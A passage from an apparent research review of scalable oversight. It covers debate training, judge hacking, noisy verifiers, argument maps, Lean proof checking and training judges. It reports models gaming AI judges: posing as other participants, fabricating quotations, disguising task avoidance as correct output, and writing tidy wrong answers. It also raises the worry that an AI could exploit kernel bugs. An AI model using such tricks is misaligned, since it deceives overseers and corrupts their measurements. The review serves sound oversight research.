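The two-point gain is small and comes from only three runs without Bob and four with him. The absence of a collapse in accuracy after the peak is more useful, because a supervisor without the true answers, which Kenton's team used to locate the peak, wouldn't know when to stop training. But some of the delay in hacking may have come from slower training, since in the debate runs the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent about half of each batch on training Bob.

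Without an opponent for Alice, the judge's performance declined because her solutions changed, even though the judge itself did not. Alice learned to write with more authority, take mathematical shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions also included text posing as another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and increasingly repeated her steps and accepted her unjustified claims.

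Alice developed fewer of these habits when Bob was present, although she still took shortcuts. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so the result doesn't show that her arguments became more valid.

Skill at persuading the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, performance on new problems fell much more for the model trained on true answers than for the one trained on the judge's verdicts. This may be because a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, whereas each question needs its own mathematics.

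The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were now most reliable when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, and least reliable when there was no critique. With the reply, Alice's accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. The debates were still far from honest, with Bob often fabricating quotations and Alice answering with emphatic accusations.

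### Word limits and numbered steps

Bob can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the judge favoured long critiques, so Bob's critiques grew much longer. He won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton's team now thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the players.

The team therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Bob could still reason privately at any length. All three limits worked, though at 150 words he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. His default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did. Some of his objections identified steps Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

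Word limits make it especially hard to rebut arguments that fail only as a whole. Bob can point out an arithmetic slip in one sentence, but showing that a term changed meaning between two distant steps requires quoting both, explaining the difference and saying why it matters. Debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments rarely managed this in short statements.

Even a critic that recognises a flaw may fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, the DeepMind team rewarded Bob using the true answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or its first assessment may have been too hard to change.

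The team also tried to make the judge's work easier without an opponent, by having Alice write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect the format diverted effort from the mathematics. They did not study these transcripts in detail, so nobody knows whether the judge approved steps that looked fine individually but did not form a correct solution together. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions also failed, and led to faster hacking.

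Judges that score each step separately have similar problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, a model trained against a step-scoring judge lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its solutions, which suggests the judge was partly rewarding how the steps sounded. In another, using step scores as the reward for a small model cut its accuracy on school-level word problems from 71% to 31%.

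### Why the debate-training studies differ

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. As Kenton's team summarises their results, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. It harshly attacked right and wrong solutions alike, and the weak judge rejected more and more correct work. The critic also swayed a judge as capable as the debaters, but more slowly. These early results came from a single random seed.

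Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so solutions can improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most correct solutions go unrewarded, but a correct solution still receives more reward on average than a wrong one.

Problem difficulty probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Kenton's team points out that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of the problems it was given, and that the judging was nearly as easy. When most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real errors to find, so false objections may be its easiest way to win. Solutions to the DeepMind problems contained more real errors for Bob to find.

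The judges also differed. The DeepMind judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself, so it had some way to check Bob's claims. When the team weakened this judge, Bob started bluffing in that experiment too.

Speaking order also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. The critic spoke last in the study by Wells and colleagues, even in the longer version where the proposer could reply. Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment, but his word limit restrained him. The DeepMind team attributes his advantage to seeing Alice's solution before writing his critique, whereas she has to prepare for any objection. No study has varied difficulty, judge strength and speaking order separately.

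Full training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) instead used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If a pool contains K answers, this method selects the answer ranked r from the bottom with probability (r/K)^N − ((r − 1)/K)^N. With 50 answers and N = 10, it selects the judge's top-scored answer 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. The researchers generated 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question.

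Selecting coding solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic countered this. Letting the proposer reply helped further on coding and on visual puzzles, but reduced accuracy on Lean proofs. Using the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

The last finding seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic and may have been worse. The difference in methods may explain the conflict. Selection is limited to answers that the original model already produces, and it is done separately for each question. Over many updates, training can teach a model new habits that it applies to every question, including habits that defeat a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main analysis, too few to rule out a modest benefit from a better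 critic.

Its critics had no private reasoning either. They often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that untrained debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Training can give the critic that advantage, but it also rewards the critic for inventing flaws. Even so, Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that self-play training improved judges' accuracy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

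### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons at length before giving a score might be harder to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general requests such as essay writing, with no opponent. They trained smaller judges to imitate the scores of a strong reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored directly. The researchers then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges, and used the reference judge to score those models' responses.

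Every model trained against a direct-scoring judge eventually hacked it, and larger judges only delayed this. When the judge had instead learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, the models trained against it also scored highly with the reference judge, which made the training look successful.

One of these models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, learned to avoid the task and add text that made this look like the correct response. It did so consistently in the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. Changing the reference judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

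Training against a small reasoning judge and a larger direct-scoring judge had very different results, although the two had scored almost the same in tests on fixed examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the reasoning judge scored 0.86 and the direct-scoring judge scored 0.88.

The finding is a problem for extending debate to tasks without known answers, where the DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. If a trick that works on the small judge also works on the powerful one, the measurements will show improvement while the work gets worse.

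### Random and systematic errors

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that training works well even with imperfect judges. They trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions, using rewards from AI judges that checked answers against lists of criteria. Three stronger models then scored the trained models. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, cost about 99% less to run as a judge than the stronger models, and training with it produced 95% as much improvement as training with the best judge tested.

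A judge's agreement with the stronger models only roughly predicted how well training would go. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76 for agreement. Training with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Qwen3 8B as its judge ended up worse than before. Very weak judges could also do harm.

Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test for biases that a model could learn to exploit, and their final scores came from AI judges, which might share such biases. They also trained for only about 100 steps, whereas the models trained against reasoning judges began to score rapidly higher only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Steps in the two studies are not directly comparable, but Plesner and colleagues' models might have found exploits with longer training.

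Whether a faulty judge is good enough depends on the kind of errors it makes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the solution is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a format or a keyword.

When the judge makes random errors, the reward still favors right solutions, but less strongly. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a wrong solution and b the chance that it rejects a right one. A right solution earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is J = 1 − a − b. If the judge accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.5, half of what it would be if the judge made no errors.

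Gupta and Joshi describe a model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In an earlier paper, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also found that training could withstand some random errors, but they noted that AI judges' errors are neither uniform nor independent.

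Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. Moderate random errors and some systematic rejections delayed learning. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only slowed training, because one model learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular polite opening word, accuracy stalled at about 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect checker. When the word was the name of a programming language, accuracy fell below 1%. The polite word was usually followed by sound reasoning, but the language name led the model to write code-like text and make up the result.

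The error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. In one version, the checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. Accepting errors in only one direction reduced the initial error rate but made the final result worse. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to restart stalled training, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. In most cases, the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working.

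A judge that mistakes fluency for validity will wrongly accept some arguments, and training can exploit this systematic error because a debater can write fluently on any question. An opponent can reduce these wrongful acceptances, but a dishonest opponent adds wrongful rejections. Debate may still be worth using if it replaces some wrongful acceptances with wrongful rejections, because wrongful acceptances can stop or reverse learning, while wrongful rejections mostly slow it. This benefit disappears if the opponent wins every time, because right and wrong solutions then receive the same reward and J falls to zero.

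## Argument maps and machine-checked proofs

A judge who mistakes fluent writing for a valid argument may do better with an argument map, which puts each claim in its own box and uses arrows to show which claims support which. A map has no fluent prose to hide a gap. A machine-checked proof goes further, because a computer program rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before. Maps can represent arguments on almost any subject, but someone still has to judge the claims. Machine-checked proofs leave much less to judge, but they cover few of the questions a supervisor of AI systems would ask.

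### Drawing the structure

In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts. The claim is what the speaker wants the listener to accept, and the data are the facts that support it. The warrant is the general rule connecting the data to the claim, and the backing is the reason to trust that rule. For example, "the inspector found no significant cracks" is data for the claim that a bridge is safe. The warrant is that bridges without significant cracks are safe, and engineering studies might provide the backing. The other two parts are a qualifier, such as "probably", and a rebuttal, which names the exceptions. Speakers often leave the warrant unstated, so a listener who tries to write it down may discover that it is doubtful. But labelling the parts doesn't show whether they are any good. As *Characterizing Student Reasoning with Multiple Representations of Molecular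 Structure* explains, Toulmin's scheme describes an argument's structure but not whether the evidence and warrant are appropriate in a particular field.

Modern maps use boxes and arrows. In the version that Cullen, Fan and colleagues taught to students (*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, 2018), claims that need each other form a single reason, and claims that support the conclusion independently form separate reasons. Unstated premises have a dashed border. The grouping shows how much damage an objection does. If an objection defeats one claim in a group, that whole reason fails. But as the textbook chapter *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* points out, another reason may still be strong enough to establish the conclusion.

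Take this short argument with three flaws:

> The bridge is safe to use. In March an inspector found no significant cracks in it, and a bridge with no significant cracks is safe. Her inspection was reliable because she is careful. We know that she is careful because her inspection was reliable.

As an indented map, it looks like this:

- (1) The bridge is safe to use now, because
  - (2) it had no significant cracks in March, because
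    - (3) an inspector found none, and
    - (4) her inspection was reliable, because
      - (5) she is careful, because
        - (6) her inspection was reliable
  - (7) a bridge with no significant cracks is safe to use, and
  - (8, unstated) no significant cracks have appeared since March.

The mapper can find the missing premise, claim 8, by asking whether claims 2 and 7 are enough to establish claim 1, although a careless mapper might not ask. The circle is also easy to see, because claim 6 repeats claim 4. In a diagram with arrows, the two claims would share a box and the arrows would form a loop. But if the text had said "her work can be trusted" the second time, the mapper might have drawn a new box and hidden the circle.

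The third flaw is a change of meaning, and the map doesn't reveal it. Suppose the inspector recorded only cracks wider than two millimetres and called those "significant". Claim 7 is true only if "significant" means large enough to weaken the bridge, and a narrow crack in the wrong place might do that. Claims 2 and 7 seem to fit together because they use the same word. The map may make the problem harder to notice, since it separates each claim from the surrounding text that shows what the word means.

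Contradictory premises can also go unnoticed in an argument map. The claim that a new bus route will run full could be in one branch and the claim that it will always have free seats in another, with nothing connecting them unless the mapper had already noticed the conflict.

### Teaching people to map arguments

Cullen and colleagues ran the most informative trial of mapping as a way to teach reasoning. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton University took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They also spent about five and a half hours a week on mapping exercises and received individual feedback. The 56 students in the control group took ordinary courses. Before and after the semester, both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

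The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, and the control students 0.5 more. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.04. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and low scorers tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced the advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which was still significant.

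LSAT questions are about short prose passages and come without maps, so the gain carried over to ordinary text. In a separate comparison, a marker rated 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in a philosophy lecture course, without knowing who had taken the seminar. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher overall, and the largest difference was in how well the writers understood the arguments.

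However, the trial can't show how much of this was due to the maps, because the control students had no comparable training in analysing arguments. A seminar with equally intensive exercises and feedback but no diagrams might have worked as well. The university's enrolment rules also prevented random assignment, though Cullen and colleagues mainly recruited control students who had wanted to take the seminar.

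Other studies report similar gains but have weaker designs. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. Van Gelder has developed mapping software. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, and 0.85 in the 15 studies with the most mapping. Other reviews had found gains of about 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from critical-thinking courses in general. At the time, no randomised trial had compared a mapping course with a similar course without maps.

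The size of the measured gains also depends on the test. Many of the earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which Cullen and colleagues consider unreliable. When students in more recent studies took both that test and LSAT questions, their gains on the LSAT questions were only about a third as large. The Princeton result may therefore be unusually good.

*Charting the field* (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and found that the evidence had grown without becoming much stronger. Thirty-four of the studies were quasi-experiments, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. An earlier meta-analysis of a broader category, software for arguing in groups, found a gain of 0.39 standard deviations in argumentation skills and none in knowledge of the subject, according to a summary by TUM Clearinghouse (2023). A judge with this kind of training might analyse arguments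 better but would still depend on the debaters for facts.

### Reading other people's maps

Most debate judges would read a map that someone else had made, which is a different task from making one. In a pilot experiment described in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma randomly assigned Americans to read an argument for a wall on the Mexican border as either prose or a map with the same content.

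Readers of the prose rated the argument as more intelligent if they already supported the wall. Among readers of the map, prior views no longer predicted the ratings. To test whether people were just impressed by a diagram, the researchers later tried a jumbled map, which put the same claims in places that made no logical sense. The bias returned, with opponents of the wall giving the argument an average rating of 3.6 and supporters giving it 4.8, much as they had with the prose.

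This is encouraging, because belief bias is one of the main reasons judges accept bad arguments. But the study was a small pilot with many outcome measures, and it tested only one argument, without a flawed version for comparison. Opponents of the wall rated the map more highly than the prose and became slightly more supportive of the wall after reading the map. If the argument was good, the map helped them judge it fairly, but a map that made people equally receptive to a bad argument would be harmful.

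Making an accurate map from prose can be surprisingly hard even for philosophers, according to Van Gelder. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues asked people to analyse two articles of about 2,000 words using Toulmin's parts. The method helped them evaluate and communicate the argument in only one of the articles, and their diagrams of the same text varied greatly. Two judges could therefore reach different verdicts because they had drawn different maps.

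A language model could draw the map instead, but it might make the same mistakes as a model judge. The models that filled in a missing rule when they assessed logic puzzles could do so again while mapping, and the judge would then not see the gap. Models did translate those puzzles accurately into symbols for the formal checker, but every sentence in the puzzles had an exact translation, whereas ordinary prose usually has several possible ones.

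The debaters could also draw their own maps and challenge each other's. But a map doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the flaw, as OpenAI's researchers discovered with the argument trees from their 2020 physics debates.

### Computing which arguments survive

Once a map shows which arguments attack which, a simple procedure can determine which ones to accept. Phan Minh Dung introduced this method, called abstract argumentation, in 1995. It uses only the attacks between arguments, not their content.

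A set of arguments defends an argument if, for every attack on it, something in the set attacks the attacker. The procedure starts with an empty set, adds every argument that the set defends, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is the grounded extension, and there is exactly one for any map. Suppose a debate about the bridge contains four arguments:

- A: The bridge is safe, because the March inspection found no significant cracks.
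- B: A photograph from last week shows a wide crack. (Attacks A.)
- C: The photograph shows a different bridge. (Attacks B.)
- D: The photograph includes this bridge's number plate. (Attacks C.)

| Round | Accepted arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | Nothing attacks D. |
| 2 | D and B | Only C attacks B, and D attacks C. |
| 3 | D and B | B attacks A, and no accepted argument attacks B. |

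The accepted set is {B, D}, so the procedure rejects the claim that the bridge is safe. If C also attacked D, for example because the number plate looked forged, every argument would have an attacker and the procedure would accept none of them. It would then leave the claim undecided, which may be the right response to an unresolved dispute.

The method makes it hard to overlook an unanswered objection, but it accepts anything that nobody attacks. If D were false but plausible, and the opponent didn't challenge it, the result would be the same. The method also treats each argument as a single unit, so it can't detect a gap inside one. A debater with an obfuscated argument would do well under these rules because the opponent can't find anything specific to attack.

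### Graded maps and language models

Later versions give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and include support as well as attack. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) combines this with language models in a system called ArgLLMs. The model writes an argument for a claim and one against it, then scores each argument. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those arguments. A fixed formula then combines the scores into a final strength for the claim, and the system calls the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

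The formula first combines all the supporting arguments. If their strengths are s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined strength is

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The strengths of the attacking arguments combine in the same way to give a. If the claim starts with strength b, its final strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a) when s is larger than a, and b − b(a − s) otherwise. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, it ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575.

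The formula treats supporting arguments as separate reasons, which would be a serious mistake for a conjunctive argument. If someone entered forty necessary steps as supporting arguments, each with strength 0.98, the combined strength would be almost exactly 1. But if each step independently had a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all forty were true would be about 45%. Completely refuting one step would make the argument fail but barely change its combined strength. ArgLLMs avoid this by making each box a self-contained argument, but then any gap between the steps is hidden inside the box.

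Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three collections of 500 claims each, half of them true. The collections covered common misconceptions, questions that require several facts, and medical exam problems. The table gives the accuracy of the shallower version with OpenAI's models. "Step-by-step reasoning" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model and claims | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Map, claim starts at 0.5 | Map, claim starts at the model's estimate |
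|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several facts | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

The maps matched the other methods only when they started from the model's own estimate of whether the claim was true. When the verdict depended on the arguments alone, the maps were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate than a direct answer. Most of the useful information therefore came from the model's initial estimate rather than the map.

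The main benefit is that people can see what produced the verdict and challenge it. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it gave a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the verdict became correct. Freedman and colleagues also proved that raising the score of an argument on one side can never help the other side. But the user in this example still had to notice the fallacy by reading the argument.

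Several newer systems build on this one. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses the map's calculation during training, both to improve the scores and to reward the model that writes the arguments. An older project, *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues), trained a model to debate against itself using ArgRank, a score that rates each side of a debate by methods from network theory and draws on the idea that beliefs gain credibility by fitting together. In training, a formula like this replaces the judge, and a debater can learn to exploit its mistakes as it could a judge's. For example, a set of false claims could score well because the claims support one another.

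The original system did badly on real debates. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested it on six collections, including Supreme Court cases and public debates. The system predicted the outcome correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a language model answering directly. The paper's own method, which bases the arguments on what each speaker said, reached 78.4%. But that method starts from the estimate of a second model designed to give probabilities for fixed answers. The second model scored 77.0% alone, so the map added only 1.4 points.

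These figures measure how well a system predicts which side won, for example by gaining more audience support. They don't show which side was right. A system could score well by recognising arguments that persuade people, including flawed ones.

Han and colleagues also used Dung's method to check facts against documents from the web. When two documents conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. A language model then gives the final answer. When the model was given only the documents that survived, it was more accurate than ordinary document search in all six comparisons and reached 87.5% on one set of claims. On a set called CONFACT, however, the model did better when it was given all the documents and told which ones had survived.

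The same study included a comparison close to what debate research needs. One model judge received only the text of the arguments, while another also received the links between them, the strength scores and the initial estimate of the answer. Because the second judge received the scores and the estimate as well as the links, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the map. A better test would give judges the same debate as either a transcript or a map, with a known flaw in some of the arguments, and measure how often they find it.

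### What Lean checks

Formal proof is the strictest way to make an argument's structure explicit. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Users write the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof as code. Lean has been the most popular program of this kind among mathematicians, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

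A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. Plausibility isn't part of this check, so fluent writing can't influence the result. Lean would reject the flawed proof about the square root of n that many students accepted, because one step relies on the false claim that every increasing sequence tends to infinity. A circular proof also fails, because a theorem can rely only on results that come before it. A word can't change its meaning partway through, because each name in the code refers to one definition.

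Machine checking lets people trust an argument without reading every line, even when the argument is extremely long and every step matters. Debate protocols handle arguments of this kind worst. In 2026, Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that its author was asked to look at the proof and ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which could run the check.

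The kernel is a program, so it can contain mistakes. AI systems found several in 2026, and people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a mistake instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen this happen except when someone asked the AI to try. The remedy is to check each proof with several independent kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new one, con-leche, which comes with a proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

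### What Lean doesn't check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement means what a reader thinks it means. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

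A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Suppose the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had checked "Fermat's Last Theorem" would wrongly conclude that it had checked the real theorem.

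A statement that depends on many definitions can take a lot of work to check. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven mathematicians support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

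OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows both the value of formal proofs and this limitation. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not. Lean catches a sign error in a proof because the later steps no longer follow. However, Retraction Watch reported that all three withdrawals came from a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the withdrawals are weak evidence of how error rates compare between manuscripts with and without it.

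A manuscript can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the manuscript, not the conjecture. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who is told that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that its main result has been formally proved.

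### Why most oversight questions don't fit

Until recently, formal proofs took too much effort to be worth using for most purposes. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites a project to prove that the core of an operating system was correct. Its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software. Language models now do much of this work. Langley points out that once the statement being proved is right, in principle it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains.

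This makes writing the right statement the main difficulty, even for software. Suppose a supervisor asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement. The supervisor should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI system rewarded for proofs that pass could learn to look for such omissions.

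Most questions about AI systems are harder to state than this. A supervisor might ask whether a research plan contains sabotage, whether a summary is misleading or whether a medicine is safe for children. Nobody has an exact definition of "misleading" that covers every case, and people would disagree about borderline ones. The answers also depend on facts about the world, which a formal proof can include only as assumptions. Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions even if the assumptions were false.

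Putting the bridge argument into Lean would still expose one of its flaws, because the author would have to give "significant" a single definition. If it meant "wider than two millimetres", the claim that bridges without significant cracks are safe would need new evidence. If it meant "large enough to weaken the bridge", the inspector's report would no longer show that there were no significant cracks. Lean would not reveal whether the inspector had missed a crack, or whether the supervisor should also have asked about the foundations.

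Debate could help people check whether a formal statement matches the intended claim, a task Lean leaves to them. An opponent who thinks a formal statement is wrong can often show it with one small example, such as three zeros for the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem or an empty list for the sorting program. The judge can check such an example without reading the proof.

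## Training judges to check a whole argument

Few of the arguments a supervisor has to judge can be formalized in Lean, so a person or a model still has to read them. Researchers have tried to improve these judges by changing the order in which they work, training them on marked steps or whole proofs, and training them against models that try to deceive them. Almost all of this work uses questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics.

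### Answering before reading

The simplest change, which needs no training, is to have the judge work out its own answer before it considers anyone else's. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* after training a model to produce answers that fool a judge.

The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each school mathematics question and judged them itself without seeing the right answer. Training then made it more likely to write the kinds of answer it had accepted. Zhou used the right answers only to measure the results. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of right answers stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers the judge accepted were tidy and shorter than before, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded right answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's pass rate did not diverge from the share of right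 answers.

The same answers also fooled other judges. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, accepted 57% of the wrong answers written before training and 77% of those written after. A panel of models from three companies, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, went from accepting 44% to 65%. Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the problem worse, because the model being trained learned to satisfy all three judges at once.

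In a sample of 128 questions, a judge told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one, it accepted 1.2% of them, or about one answer. The judge could see the submitted answer both times.

A judge that reaches its answers independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, which explains the improvement. If it solves a fraction c of the problems, it accepts at most 1 − c of the wrong answers. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%. The judge that was told to recompute accepted 71.9%, far above that limit, so it must have been copying from the answer in front of it.

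The limit offers no protection when the judge can't solve the problem, and scalable oversight is meant for such cases. If c is 10%, the judge could accept up to 90% of wrong answers. If the wrong answers vary a lot, the judge's own answer will rarely match one by chance, but the judge will still reject about 90% of right answers. Zhou found this difficulty in programming tasks, which have no single answer to match. For each task, the judge sketched its own algorithm, then assessed 16 programs. Zhou compared how often the judge approved its favourite program with how often that program passed hidden tests. Committing to its own algorithm first cut the gap from 37.8 points to 22.7 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 58.8 points to 63.7.

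Zhou's main experiment avoided this difficulty because the judge was in effect stronger than the model it judged. Both were versions of Qwen3-4B, but the answering model had to reply without reasoning first, which is why it got only 20% right.

A judge that commits to an answer first also checks only the conclusion, so a broken argument for the right answer still passes. And a judge that commits to a wrong answer may find faults in sound reasoning, as the judges of physics solutions did when researchers gave them a false answer key. For questions without an exact answer, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a marking scheme instead. Before reading the cancer-screening argument, for example, a judge could write down that only a fall in death rates would show that the programme saves lives. Writing a marking scheme takes some knowledge of the subject, but less than answering the question.

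### Scoring each step

To check reasoning directly, researchers train verifiers on solutions in which every step is labelled for correctness. These verifiers, called process reward models, score each new step. The best-known early example is the 2023 work of Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, credit it and an earlier study with showing that rewarding intermediate steps can stabilise training and improve final results.

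A verifier can approve every step of an argument that doesn't work. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested three process reward models and one other judging model. The models passed 79% to 90% of solutions with valid reasoning and a right answer, and flagged 70% to 94% of those with invalid reasoning and a wrong answer. They flagged only 42% to 68% of solutions with invalid reasoning but a right answer.

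The kind of flaw mattered even more. The models caught 74% to 91% of circular arguments, but only 18% to 49% of arguments with a piece of reasoning missing. A circular argument repeats a claim, so the fault is visible in the text. When a necessary step is missing, every remaining step can be true and deserve its high score, so a verifier that scores only the written steps can miss the gap unless it checks what the next step needs.

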